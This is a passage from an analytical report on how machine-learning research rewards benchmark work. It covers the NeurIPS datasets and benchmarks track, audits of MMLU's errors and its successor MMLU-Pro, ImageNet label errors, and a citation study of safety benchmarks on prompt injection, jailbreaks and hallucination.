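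Using papers as the reward also meant rewarding the work of building a benchmark but not of maintaining it. Authors receive the credit when the conference accepts their paper, before most other researchers have tried the benchmark. They get the same line on their CV whether or not they spend the next three years correcting the benchmark's errors.

### Submissions and acceptances

The track accepted 174 of 484 submissions over two rounds in 2021, according to Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (2021). NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives the later submission counts and the 2024 acceptance rate. In the table, the main programme's figures come from Paper Copilot for 2021 to 2024 and from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025)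 for the last row.

| Year | Submissions to the track | Submissions to the main programme | Track submissions per 100 main ones | Track acceptance rate | Main acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 9,122 | 5.3 | 36.0% | 25.6% |
| 2023 | 987 | 12,345 | 8.0 | – | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 11.6 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 9.2 | – | 24.5% |

The organisers' two posts about 2025 do not include an acceptance rate for the track. The 2024 rate implies that the track accepted about 460 papers that year, about 33 times the 14 that Vanschoren counted for 2020. The number of papers in the main programme roughly doubled over the same four years. Datasets and benchmarks grew from 0.7% of NeurIPS papers to roughly 10%, although the track also accepts some work that Vanschoren may not have counted, such as simulated environments for training AI systems.

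In its first year, the track accepted a much larger share of submissions than the main programme. By 2024 the rates were almost the same, which the track's chairs cite as a first step towards matching the main programme's standards. Similar acceptance rates are weak evidence of equal standards, since the papers submitted to each track could differ greatly in quality. But an author choosing between the two tracks in 2024 could no longer expect a better chance of acceptance in the datasets and benchmarks track.

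Submissions to the track grew less steadily than NeurIPS suggests in a second post about the 2025 track, which describes them as doubling every year through 2024. The rise from 484 to 987 took two years. Submissions rose by 84% in 2024 but by only 10% in 2025, when submissions to the main programme rose by 38%.

### How reviewers judge a dataset

The track had 2,680 reviewers in 2025. Each of its 281 area chairs oversaw the reviews of a batch of papers, and 41 senior area chairs oversaw the area chairs. The track's chairs found that reviewers' scores separated good papers from weaker ones less well than in the main programme. They thought scores could be higher and closer together because a dataset is rarely "technically incorrect" in the way that a method can fail to work, and because the value of a dataset is partly a matter of opinion. For example, a dataset that fills a gap for a small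 field may be worth as much as another test for a popular problem.

The chairs therefore asked senior area chairs to rank the papers in their batches after discussing them with the area chairs. They had also done this in 2024, when the senior area chairs explained their rankings in live meetings. In 2025 the chairs used a form instead, and asked them to detail the merits of any paper below the track's average score of 4.25. With 1,995 submissions, each senior area chair ranked about 49 papers on average. The ranking could get a useful dataset accepted despite mediocre scores, but it also made the outcome of a borderline paper depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

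For years, reviewers could also see who had written many of the papers. NeurIPS required single-blind review in 2021, meaning that reviewers know the authors' names but not the reverse. The NeurIPS (2025) call for papers still listed single-blind submissions as a feature of the track. Single-blind review let researchers submit datasets that can't be anonymised, but it may have helped well-known labs, which already supply most of the heavily used datasets. NeurIPS made double-blind review the default for 2026, with exceptions for datasets that can't be anonymised.

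The rules on access to data have become stricter too. In 2021 authors could host their data wherever they liked, as long as they kept it available and took responsibility for maintaining it. According to Vanschoren's slides, quite a few of the datasets and benchmarks are no longer accessible. Since 2025, authors have had to use a lasting public host and describe their data in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. More than 80% of the accepted papers that year used the established data-sharing sites Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML. In the first round of submissions, 11.9% lacked licence information and 4.9% lacked a dataset description.

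Software can check most of this, and NeurIPS now gives reviewers an automated report on each dataset. The report covers, for example, whether the link works and whether the authors have filled in the required fields. A test set with a hundred wrong answers could pass all these checks, so reviewers still have to look for errors in the data.

### The 2025 survey

After announcing its decisions in 2025, NeurIPS ran an anonymous survey that 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Among the reviewers, 77% said the datasets were easy to access, and about 10% had trouble, mostly with broken links or very large files. Eleven percent had judged the paper without directly inspecting the data, which makes acceptance a weaker sign of a dataset's quality.

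That is only about 17 people, and the respondents were just 6% of the track's reviewers. The true share may well be higher, because people who answer a voluntary survey are probably more conscientious than average. It is also unclear how much the other 89% did. A reviewer who opened the file and read ten questions had inspected the data, but would probably miss errors that affect 3% of the answers. Acceptance shows that reviewers found a benchmark well designed and well described, but it does not validate the benchmark.

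Most authors (58%) agreed that the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough. A quarter, or about 210 people, said review quality needed to improve. Their complaints included reviewers who didn't engage with replies, feedback that seemed AI-generated, and too much emphasis on new methods over real-world impact. NeurIPS doesn't report how many authors made each complaint, or whether those with rejected papers were more critical, as one would expect.

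The complaint about novelty is important even if only a few dozen people made it, because this was one of the problems the founders wanted to solve. They wanted the track to have the main programme's prestige but different criteria. The chairs have since brought its reviewing closer to the main programme's to protect that prestige. Reviewers used to the main programme may expect a clever method in a paper whose value lies in its data. The organisers also admit that too few of the track's reviewers have expertise in fields such as medicine. A reviewer who can't judge whether a medical question is worth asking may judge the method instead.

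### Mostly new datasets

NeurIPS found that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. Vanschoren and Yeung roughly classified 55% of the papers from 2021, the track's first year, as new datasets, 20% as benchmarks and 25% as a combination, so about 80% included new data. The two classifications may not match exactly, but there is no sign that the track moved away from new datasets as it grew.

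Authors could submit other kinds of work from the start. The 2021 announcement invited audits of existing datasets, and about 15% of that year's papers covered meta-analysis, ethics or explainability. One was Koch and colleagues' study of dataset use. So researchers could publish a critical study of benchmarks at NeurIPS five years before the track changed its name.

At most 16% of the 2025 papers could have been audits with no new data, and the real share was probably much smaller, because that 16% also includes software tools and new tests built from existing data. An audit that released a corrected version of an old test set might count among the other 84%, though. Judging whether reviewers favoured new datasets would require the acceptance rate for each kind of paper. If researchers submitted very few audits, reviewers could have treated them all fairly and still accepted almost none.

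A successful dataset attracts far more citations than an audit, so researchers would have a reason to prefer building datasets even if reviewers treated both kinds of paper equally.

### The 2026 change of name

NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets. The organisers explained that conclusions about AI systems often depend as much on what researchers measure and the assumptions they make as on the systems themselves. They wanted to treat evaluation as a subject of research that people can reproduce, audit and improve. Submissions don't have to introduce a new model or outperform an existing one, and the new scope explicitly includes reproductions and stress tests of earlier evaluations, studies of saturation, and negative results.

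The organisers still welcome new benchmarks "when scientifically justified", a condition they did not attach to analyses of why existing benchmarks fail. Authors who submit datasets must now explain what claims about AI systems their data can support, and a large dataset without this explanation is not enough.

Authors also had to choose a main type for their paper, and NeurIPS's 2026 reviewing guidelines include separate criteria for each. These are the criteria for four of the types:

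| Type of paper | What makes it significant | What makes it original |
|---|---|---|
| New dataset | The specific claims it supports, with their assumptions and limits | A subject, set of tasks or way of collecting data that makes new claims possible |
| Benchmark design or analysis | It fills a meaningful gap or allows reliable comparison | A new design, or an analysis that reveals something about existing benchmarks |
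| Evaluation tool | It fills a real gap and many people could adopt it | A design that goes meaningfully beyond existing tools |
| Reproduction, audit or stress test | It reveals how robust or limited existing evaluations are | New insights, such as ways in which an evaluation fails |

These criteria help people who find problems. A researcher who shows that a popular benchmark ranks systems incorrectly now has a category that fits, and reviewers have instructions to count the finding as original. Someone who checks 5,000 answers and finds nearly all of them correct has a weaker case, although the benchmark's users would benefit from knowing this. A person who maintains an old evaluation tool has an even weaker case, because a tool has to go beyond existing ones to count as original.

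NeurIPS's 2026 FAQ gives ImageNet as an example of work that belongs in the track, along with *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, a 2025 paper that reported negative experimental results about AI in healthcare. The FAQ also lets authors keep part of a test set private so that it doesn't leak into training data, but the public part has to be the paper's main contribution. This lets reviewers and other researchers inspect the data, but it also means that authors can't get a paper into the track mainly for the private part, which is the best protected against leaks.

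It is too early to say whether the new scope has changed which papers the track accepts. NeurIPS's 2026 call for papers set 24 September for decisions, and the organisers' explanations of the new scope all came out before then, so they contain no counts of submissions or acceptances. NeurIPS could easily publish a breakdown by paper type, because authors had to state it. Even a clear rise in audits might not mean that researchers are doing more of them, because the organisers expect the wider scope to attract work that authors used to send to the main programme.

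### Separate outlets for reproductions

People who repeat published experiments have another route to NeurIPS. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist, started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) in 2018 at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce its results and reported what happened. It became a popular teaching exercise, and a course at the University of Amsterdam built its curriculum around it.

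The challenge's organisers faced the same problem as the benchmark track's founders. In NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026), they write that machine learning's usual standard of novelty does not easily reward reproductions, which propose no new architecture, set no record and introduce no dataset. To encourage serious effort, the organisers gradually increased the rewards. They first published reports in ReScience, a journal for reproductions. In 2022 they arranged for authors to present posters at NeurIPS, and in 2023 they moved publication to the better-known journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They held their own conference at Princeton in 2025, and the challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

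Authors first have to get their paper into TMLR, with minor revisions at most. The challenge's committee then briefly checks that the paper suits the track, and the authors present it at NeurIPS. But NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) specifies that these papers are not part of the NeurIPS proceedings. Authors can list a journal article and a conference presentation, whereas an audit accepted to the Evaluations & Datasets track would give them a NeurIPS paper. By Vanschoren's reasoning about familiar rewards, the NeurIPS paper probably helps a job candidate more, though a hiring committee that respects TMLR may see little difference.

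The two tracks overlap. NeurIPS suggests that authors send general insights about evaluation to Evaluations & Datasets, and replications and stress tests of particular benchmarks to the reproducibility track. For people who check benchmarks, the reproducibility track has the advantage of explicitly welcoming studies that confirm earlier results. Its main drawback is that it covers only claims published since 2025. If the committee applies this strictly, nobody can use the track to check ImageNet or other older test sets that thousands of papers depend on.

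MLRC (2026) lists only 16 accepted papers for the first official track, with presentations due in Sydney on 10 December 2026. Two of them reproduce the same paper on interpreting neural networks, and two others reproduce the same fairness method. Judging by their titles, most of the papers evaluate methods rather than benchmarks. An exception is *WAREX*, which uses existing benchmarks to test how reliable AI agents are on the web. Pascal Iversen and colleagues won the best paper award for using AI agents to audit the code behind NeurIPS 2025 papers. If agents can do such work well, checking will take much less effort, and a lack of credit may discourage it less.

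In 2025 some researchers proposed that machine-learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques. A correction would then reach the same audience as the original mistake, and its authors would get similar recognition. But a track that accepts only critiques would reward people for finding fault, just as conferences now reward them for novelty, and would exclude careful checks that found no errors. The best-qualified reviewers would often be the authors under criticism or their close colleagues. Committees might also see a separate track as second-rate, a perception the benchmark track's founders worked to avoid.

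The 2026 reproducibility track avoids the first objection by accepting both successful and failed replications. It can still publish pointed criticism. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critical analysis of a popular method for choosing a language model's next word, won one of its outstanding paper awards.

### A correction or an excess

The track can be seen as correcting an old undervaluation of benchmark work, or as encouraging researchers to produce more test sets than anyone needs. The evidence for the first view is fairly strong on publication, since NeurIPS would have been very unlikely to accept about 460 papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2024 under the rules that had let in 14. Some of the papers would otherwise have gone to other conferences, so the track increased the total supply of benchmarks by less than the rise in NeurIPS papers. But researchers who need a NeurIPS paper still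 benefit when their work appears there instead of at a less prestigious conference.

The argument that there are too many benchmarks is based on the facts that most papers in the track introduce new data and most new benchmarks get little use. But the available counts of little-used benchmarks don't show how many came from NeurIPS. Most papers about new methods also get little use, and few people consider that a reason to stop publishing them.

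An unpopular benchmark can do more damage than an unpopular method because it adds to the number of results that nobody can compare. An unpopular method mostly wastes its authors' and reviewers' time. A popular benchmark can also mislead a whole field if reviewers missed its errors.

The timing suggests that the track was not the only cause of the growth. Researchers could publish NeurIPS papers through the track from 2021, but the largest known jump in submissions came in 2024, when language models were quickly saturating older tests and researchers needed new ones. The track's entry into the main proceedings in 2022 might also have had a delayed effect. Comparing NeurIPS with similar conferences that had no such track would help to separate these explanations.

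Releasing benchmarks used to be undervalued. On balance, the track has corrected this, and there is no good evidence that it has led to too many benchmarks overall. It did much less for validation, even though audits were always eligible. The organisers seem to hold a similar view, since they now ask authors to justify new benchmarks and give reviewers separate criteria for audits.

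## MMLU, its errors and its successors

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models. An audit of its errors and a harder replacement both came out in June 2024, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the credit researchers get for releasing, checking and replacing a benchmark.

### How MMLU became a standard test

MMLU was itself a response to the saturation of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks on which models had reached human level within about a year of each release. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted to test specialised knowledge that people have to study to acquire. Students gathered 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press books.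 The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and about 14,000 of them form the test set.

Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 up to five solved examples and then a new question. They counted the letter from A to D with the highest probability under the model as its answer. The largest version scored 43.9%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score 89.8%.

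This design suited the reports that labs publish about their models. Scoring needs no human judges, one number summarises a wide range of knowledge, and early scores left plenty of room for improvement. *UL2* (2022), a paper on a new language model, has a subsection on MMLU and reports a score of 39.2%. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) cites both MMLU and MATH, a mathematics benchmark that shares five of MMLU's seven authors, so those five people each received two citations from one model report. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) called MMLU the de facto standard for evaluating language models in *MMLU-Pro*.

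### Checking 5,700 questions

Bloggers and a YouTube channel had pointed out mistakes in MMLU before Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked it systematically in *Are We Done with MMLU?*. They randomly sampled 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 expert co-authors reviewed all 5,700. For each question, they judged whether the wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the official answer.

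They also looked for each question's original source, which often explained the error. Some chemistry questions had lost their correct answer when somebody cut five options down to four. One item in the logical fallacies section had lost the instruction to name the fallacy, leaving only an argument about a spoiled person called Timothy.

The experts found errors in 338 of the 5,700 questions. Weighting each subject by its size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions have errors. Only 1.42% have a wrong official answer. The others are unclear, or have no correct option or several. These were the five worst subjects:

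| Subject | Questions in the test set | Errors per 100 checked | Most common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | Wrong official answer (33) |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | Unclear question (14) |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | Wrong official answer (21) |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | Several correct answers (11) |
| Human sexuality | 131 | 17 | Unclear question (11) |

Virology has the highest error rate, but professional law affects the overall score more because it has many more questions. At an error rate of 18%, it would contain about 276 flawed questions, or 30% of all the flawed questions in MMLU. Many law questions assume US law without mentioning it.

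The exact rates are uncertain because experts sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. Three annotators measured their agreement in five subjects with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On whether a question had an error, their kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality.

### From one flawed question to a score

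One formal logic question in MMLU offers both (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as options. Both mean "F and L, and not C", but only the version with brackets is marked correct. A model that understands the logic but chooses the version without brackets loses 0.8 percentage points on the 126 formal logic questions and 0.007 points on the whole test.

MMLU has roughly 900 flawed questions, but luck on them mostly averages out. If two models each had an even chance of being marked right on each flawed question, their totals would typically differ by about 20 questions, or 0.15 points. A systematic advantage, such as having memorised the official answers from training data, could put one model several points ahead of an equally knowledgeable one, at a time when the leading models were about one point apart. Gema and colleagues found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as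 well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones, and they suspect memorisation.

### How the rankings changed

Gema and colleagues compared the scores of ten leading models in the five subjects with the most flawed questions, with and without those questions. In virology, the models scored between 55% and 60% on the original test and between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone. The original test therefore badly understated the models' ability in virology.

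The evidence on rankings is weaker. Among ten models tested on virology, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first when only sound questions were counted. The larger reported rise, from 16th place to first, compares its rank among more than 50 models on a public leaderboard with its rank among these ten. Only 43 sound virology questions remained in the sample, so three correct answers separated first place from last.

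Flawed questions can't explain the most dramatic change, the fall in GPT-4's human sexuality score from 91% to 43%, which put it last of the ten. A score of 91% on 131 questions means about 12 wrong answers. Even if all 12 were among the 83 sound questions in the sample, GPT-4 would still have scored about 86% on them. Something else must have differed, such as how the researchers ran the model or extracted its answers. The comparison also leaves out the other 52 subjects, so it doesn't show whether the ranking on MMLU as a whole would change.

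### The replacement

Wang and colleagues were mainly worried about saturation. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023, and most of the leading models of early to mid-2024 still scored between 86% and 87%. They partly blamed MMLU's errors for lowering the highest achievable score. But if 6.49% of the questions contain errors, a model could still reach 93.5% by answering only the sound ones correctly, so errors alone can't explain a plateau at 87%.

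MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions. It leaves out the 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models answered correctly, and adds science and mathematics problems from three other sources. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring most questions from four options to ten, which lowers the score from guessing to about 10%. Human experts checked the answers and reviewed supposedly wrong options that a Gemini model had flagged as possibly correct.

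The new test separated the leading models much better. GPT-4o scored 72.6% and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a gap of about nine points, compared with about one point on MMLU.

Experts validating MMLU-Pro found 350 wrong answers and 385 otherwise unusable questions among the items taken from MMLU, even after a filter had removed thousands. Their corrections went into a new benchmark with its own leaderboard and results for more than 50 models. Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors remained in MMLU-Pro, so it also needed an audit.

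### Comparing the credit

Citation counts differ between databases and grow every day, so a fair comparison would have to take all three papers from one database on one date. It would also have to allow for these differences:

| | MMLU | MMLU-Redux (the audit) | MMLU-Pro (the replacement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | September 2020 | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| Age in December 2026 | 75 months | 30 months | 30 months |
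| Authors | 7 | 16 | 17 |
| Questions | 15,908 | 5,700 | 12,032 |
| Conference | ICLR 2021 | NAACL 2025 | NeurIPS benchmark track, 2024 |
| Main reason to cite it | To report a score or introduce a successor | To discuss errors or report a score on checked questions | To report a score |

Age is the easiest difference to correct for. MMLU must have two and a half times as many citations as either of the 2024 papers to match its citations per year. Even this correction is imperfect, because the field was much smaller during MMLU's first two years, before ChatGPT made language models famous.

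The MMLU audit and MMLU-Pro, the replacement benchmark, are the same age and both concern MMLU, so they make a better comparison. But they appeared at different conferences, and people use them for different purposes. Teams have to cite MMLU-Pro when they report a score on it, but they can report an ordinary MMLU score without citing the audit. MMLU-Pro therefore probably earns citations faster, and having more of them wouldn't show that it was the better or more useful paper.

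Gema and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by releasing their checked questions as a benchmark, MMLU-Redux. Other researchers can run it and report a score, which gives them a reason to cite the audit. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the study of saturation in 60 language benchmarks, covers MMLU, MMLU-Redux, MMLU-Pro and three versions in other languages. It includes most of the 60 because AI companies' reports used them repeatedly, but it includes some for other reasons, so inclusion is only rough evidence of use.

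MMLU also gains citations through its successors. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) introduces MMLU-Robust, which adds more wrong options to MMLU-Pro. The passage describing it cites both MMLU-Pro and MMLU, and mentions that parts of MMLU contain noisy data without citing the audit there. This is only one example, but it shows how a replacement can bring the original authors more credit while the people who documented the errors go unmentioned.

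People who contribute individual corrections get even less credit. Gema and colleagues invited volunteers to check the remaining 8,342 questions and to fix mistakes in the audit. Volunteers who send a large batch of corrections can have their username tagged on the hosting site, but a hiring committee is unlikely to count that as a publication.

### Why saturation favours a successor

Researchers have little reason to audit an obscure benchmark, because few people would read the result. By the time a benchmark is famous enough to be worth auditing, it may not be useful for much longer. The MMLU audit came 45 months after MMLU's release and 15 months after GPT-4 reached the level at which scores stalled.

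*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* gives a way to measure the problem. Let *s₁* and *s₅* be the best and fifth-best scores, written as fractions, and *n* the number of test questions. The saturation index *S* is:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s₁* − *s₅*) / √[(*s₁*(1 − *s₁*) + *s₅*(1 − *s₅*)) / √*n*]

*R* compares the gap between the top models with the uncertainty in their scores. When the gap is small, *S* is close to 1. In mid-2024 the best MMLU score was 87.4%. If the fifth-best was 86%, *R* was 0.32 and *S* was 0.90, which counts as very high saturation. On MMLU-Pro, the best and fifth-best scores were 72.6% and 59.1%, so *R* was 2.13 and *S* was 0.01.

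The index uses √*n* instead of *n* so that huge test sets don't dominate the results, which means it treats MMLU as if it had about 118 questions. A gap of 1.4 points on 14,000 questions would be statistically significant by an ordinary test, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether one model beats another.

Correcting MMLU's errors would still have left little room for improvement. If GPT-4o got half of the flawed questions right, its 87.4% corresponds to about 90% on the rest. Scores on a corrected test also can't be compared with those in earlier papers, and that comparability is one of the main advantages of an old benchmark. Researchers would have to re-run every model on the corrected test, so they may as well use a harder one.

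A benchmark's useful life can be very short. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* classed 29 of its 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old. The upward trend with age was not statistically significant. A careful audit that takes a year to do and publish could easily come out too late to affect how people use a benchmark.

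Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the same problem in newer tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted remarkably long but is now saturated, as are many other short, text-only tests that are easy to mark. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks itself, recommends new kinds of test, such as longer tasks, work that needs human judges, and unsolved mathematics problems. It expects these to take more time and money, which would favour well-funded groups, but cheap tests are still possible. At a staff retreat, its researchers laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked AI models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%.

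A corrected version of MMLU would still be useful for comparing small models, which score far below the test's ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* recommends that benchmark authors plan from the start how they will revise, expand or retire their tests. But revising a published benchmark mostly means more work for its authors, who would gain a new publication and a new source of citations from a paper on a successor.

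### When errors leave the rankings unchanged

An earlier audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), became widely cited despite these disadvantages. It examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a model's confident predictions, and five crowd workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was checked. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

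The study appeared in the first year of the NeurIPS benchmark track and had several advantages over an audit of one test set. It gave researchers in many fields a figure to cite when discussing labelling errors. It also came with software for finding such errors in other datasets, corrected labels, and a public website showing the mistakes. These features probably explain much of its success, although no comparison separates their effect from that of its timing or striking title. Despite the study's fame, Gema and colleagues don't cite it, though they do cite another study of ImageNet's errors.

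Northcutt and colleagues also provide the best evidence for the view that audits matter less than they seem to. When they removed the errors they had found in ImageNet, the ranking of 34 models was essentially unchanged. If people use a benchmark only to rank methods, they could reasonably ignore a few percent of wrong labels, and a hiring committee might give little weight to finding them.

But the ranking was very different on the 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which most of the crowd workers agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model that came first on the original labels, fell to 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Larger models seem to be better at reproducing the labellers' systematic mistakes. After the researchers set aside ambiguous pictures, these 1,428 made up only 2.9% of the test set, so they had little effect on the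 overall ranking. If the share rose to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50. In MMLU's virology section, a third of the sampled questions have a wrong official answer, which is far above that level.

Scores can also be inaccurate even when the ranking is stable, which matters to anyone deciding whether a model is good enough to use. Nobody can know that errors leave a ranking unchanged until someone audits the benchmark.

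## A citation study of 31 language-model safety benchmarks

MMLU and its successors are unusually famous capability benchmarks. For safety benchmarks, the most detailed citation study is *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, in which Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 31 benchmark papers with 382 other papers on the same safety topics. They found no significant difference in how fast the two groups gathered citations.

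All 413 papers are about safety, so the study tests whether building a benchmark brings more citations than other safety research, such as proposing a defence. It can't show whether safety benchmarks earn less credit than capability benchmarks, because it includes no capability benchmarks.

### Choosing the papers

The papers cover three risks of language models: prompt injection (planted text that misleads a model), jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards) and hallucination (plausible but false answers). They came out between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 1 November 2024.

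To find benchmarks, Chu and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for each topic along with words such as "benchmark" and "evaluation". They checked the 39 results by hand and dropped surveys, papers on unrelated subjects and papers that only used somebody else's benchmark. They took the control papers from four curated lists of safety research on GitHub, because searching returned too many irrelevant papers. A search for hallucination alone returned about 37,100 papers, most of which only mentioned it as background.

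All 31 benchmark papers also appear on those lists, so the two groups are more comparable than the different search methods suggest. But the lists' editors presumably leave out many obscure papers, and the results may not apply to those.

Papers that introduce both a test set and a method, as the AdvBench paper did, are also hard to classify. With so few benchmarks, classifying one paper differently can change the averages substantially. The 31 benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations, and adding one paper with 1,000 citations would double that to about 61.

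### Comparing every pair of papers

Chu and colleagues measured adoption in five ways. They counted citations, excluding self-citations, and calculated citation density, the number of citations per day since release. They also counted the scientific fields the citing papers came from. For papers with public code, they counted GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark a project, and calculated stars per day.

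Because a few very popular papers can distort an average, the researchers relied mainly on Cliff's delta, which compares ranks. Pairing each of the 31 benchmark papers with each of the 382 others gives 11,842 pairs. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the other paper has the higher citation density, minus the share in which the benchmark paper does. It is −1 if the benchmark paper is always ahead and 1 if the other paper always is. The result was −0.112, so the benchmark paper was ahead in about 56% of pairs.

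The Mann-Whitney test measures how easily chance could produce a lead like this. Even if benchmark papers were no different from the others, 31 papers drawn at random from the whole collection would still lead or trail a little. The p-value is the probability that such a draw would show a gap at least as large as the one observed. For citation density it was 0.309, or about 31%, and researchers usually call a difference significant only below 5%.

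| Measure | Cliff's delta | p-value | Pairs with the benchmark ahead (ties count half) | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | −0.130 | 0.237 | 56.5% | Other papers (47.8 against 30.6) |
| Citations per day | −0.112 | 0.309 | 55.6% | Other papers (0.114 against 0.095) |
| Fields of citing papers | −0.052 | 0.632 | 52.6% | Other papers, by 0.13 |
| GitHub stars | −0.347 | 0.004 | 67.4% | Other papers, by 55 |
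| GitHub stars per day | −0.301 | 0.012 | 65.1% | Other papers, by 0.055 |

The study found no significant difference in citations, but it could have missed a real one. With groups of this size, the benchmark paper would need more citations in about 61% of pairs for the difference to be significant. A rough 95% confidence interval for delta runs from −0.32 to 0.10, so benchmark papers could be ahead in anywhere from 45% to 66% of pairs. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large citation penalty for building safety benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out a substantial advantage.

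Benchmark papers did have significantly more GitHub stars. This comparison covers only papers with public code, which 87% of the benchmark papers had, compared with 44% of the others. Stars are weaker evidence of use than citations, since a person can star a repository with one click and may never run the benchmark. Among the benchmark papers, stars per day and citations per day were only moderately correlated, at 0.47.

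The short time span probably works against benchmarks. No paper in the study was more than 23 months old at the cut-off date, while the hypothetical benchmark in the first section overtook the rival method only in its fourth year. Checking the same 413 papers again in 2028 would be a much better test.

### Why the other papers have the higher average

On every measure, benchmark papers were ahead in most pairs, but the other papers had the higher average. This can happen when one group contains a few very successful papers. Suppose three benchmark papers have 20, 30 and 40 citations, and three other papers have 5, 10 and 135. The benchmark paper is ahead in six of the nine possible pairs, but the benchmark papers average 30 citations and the others average 50.

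Researchers in the field seem to recognise this pattern. Chu and colleagues also surveyed 42 people with experience in language-model safety. Of these, 21 thought other work had more influence than benchmarks, 17 thought benchmarks had more, and four were unsure. Three of those four commented that other work has a "higher upper bound but also a very low lower bound".

The mix of topics also explains some of the gap in averages. Benchmark papers had a higher average citation density than the other papers in prompt injection (0.075 against 0.046 per day) and in jailbreaks. In hallucination, their averages on most measures were less than 60% of the other papers'. Hallucination accounts for 42% of the benchmark papers but 27% of the others, so it lowers the benchmark papers' overall average more.

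A benchmark is plausibly the safe choice for a researcher if the paper makes it onto the curated lists. It is more doubtful that other work offers a better chance of a big hit, because a group of 31 papers could easily contain no huge successes even if benchmarks produce them just as often.

### Prominent authors

Benchmarks by prominent authors tended to get more citations. Chu and colleagues compared the highest h-index among each paper's authors with the paper's citation density and found a correlation of 0.71, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both measures rank the papers in the same order. The correlation was 0.73 for the number of citations. The most-cited author's citation count had a correlation of 0.58 with GitHub stars.

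Citation density had no significant association with company involvement, the authors' region, or whether the paper appeared at a leading conference, at another conference, or only as a preprint or workshop paper. The result for publication status was fairly close to significance (p = 0.072), and with 31 papers in three groups the test would have missed all but large differences. Of the people surveyed, 17 said that the venue affects a paper's influence and 21 said that it doesn't. Four mentioned blog posts from major labs such as OpenAI or Anthropic as another way for a paper to get attention.

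The link with the h-index might be a Matthew effect, but prominent researchers may also build better benchmarks. The study can't separate the two explanations because it has no independent measure of scientific quality. Team size could also contribute, since a large team is more likely to include someone famous and has more people to publicise the work. A successful benchmark can't have created the correlation by raising its author's h-index, because one paper can raise an h-index by at most one.

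Chu and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It included eight factors but only 31 papers, and it implied that having a more highly cited author reduces a paper's citations. They attribute that result to the small sample and treat the whole regression as exploratory.

They also calculated these correlations only for benchmark papers. An author's fame may help other safety papers just as much, so the study doesn't show that benchmark papers depend on it more. The study does suggest that the average citation rate is a poor guide to what a doctoral student without a well-known co-author can expect.

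### Running the code

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently tried to run the code of every benchmark that provided it. They used a server with four powerful graphics processors, followed each benchmark's instructions, and gave up on any code they couldn't get working within four hours. Where their results differed, Chu and colleagues used the better one. The work took more than 220 hours.

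Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without modification, which is half of the 24 that had code. Nine more ran after repairs, and three never ran. The other seven had no code to run because their authors had released nothing or only other material, such as data. Five of the 31 (16%) had flawless installation guides, and 14 had guides that led to problems. The most common faults were mismatched software library versions and file paths that existed only on the authors' own computers.

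Setting up a runnable benchmark and running its example script took about two hours on average. Of the 42 people surveyed, 32 said they would normally spend less than two hours finding out whether a benchmark's code is usable, and 36 would accept code that runs after some debugging.

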